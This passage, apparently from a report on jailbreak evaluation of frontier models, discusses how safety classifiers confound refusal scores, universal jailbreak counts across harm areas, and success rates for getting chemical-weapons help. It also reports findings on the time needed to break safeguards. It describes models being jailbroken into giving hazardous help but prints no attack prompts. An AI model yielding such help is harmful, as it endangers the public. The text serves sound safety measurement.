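When a hosted service refuses an outside tester's prompt, the refusal might come from the model or from a classifier that blocked the prompt before it reached the model. A fragile model with good filters can therefore get the same score as a robust model with none. If a jailbreak succeeds, the tester knows that every layer failed, but not whether the model detected the harm.

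The expert's combinations included no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas they included about as many as for Grok 4.3, or more. Better training on biology or a new biology filter could explain this, and it is hard to tell which. Timm and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the test requests were harmful. In chemistry and explosives, where experts had disagreed about some requests, every model called almost all the requests harmful. The models could therefore identify the harm when asked, but this test doesn't show whether they still did so during a jailbreak.

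When a closed model scores higher on safety than an open one, the difference may likewise come from its filters rather than from better refusal training. For its safety index, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models without safety classifiers. This reflects what an attacker would face, since anyone who runs an open model can leave the classifiers out.

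OpenAI and Google have released newer models since the FAR.AI tests. In November 2026 results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be about 13% for Astra and 44% for Neon. These figures can't show whether either company has improved since July, because FAR.AI and Gray Swan used different tests.

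Skilled attackers with more time can find jailbreaks that a fixed set of prompts misses. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks for every frontier system it tested. The time needed to break some systems rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, which Davies attributes to developers' investment in safeguards. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak.

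A successful jailbreak also doesn't guarantee a useful answer, as Souly and colleagues found with older models. Timm and colleagues required answers to be specific and relevant, but the people who checked the automated scores were not subject experts and did not verify that the instructions would work. The number of universal jailbreaks therefore measures how often the safeguards failed, not how much of its normal ability each jailbroken model kept.
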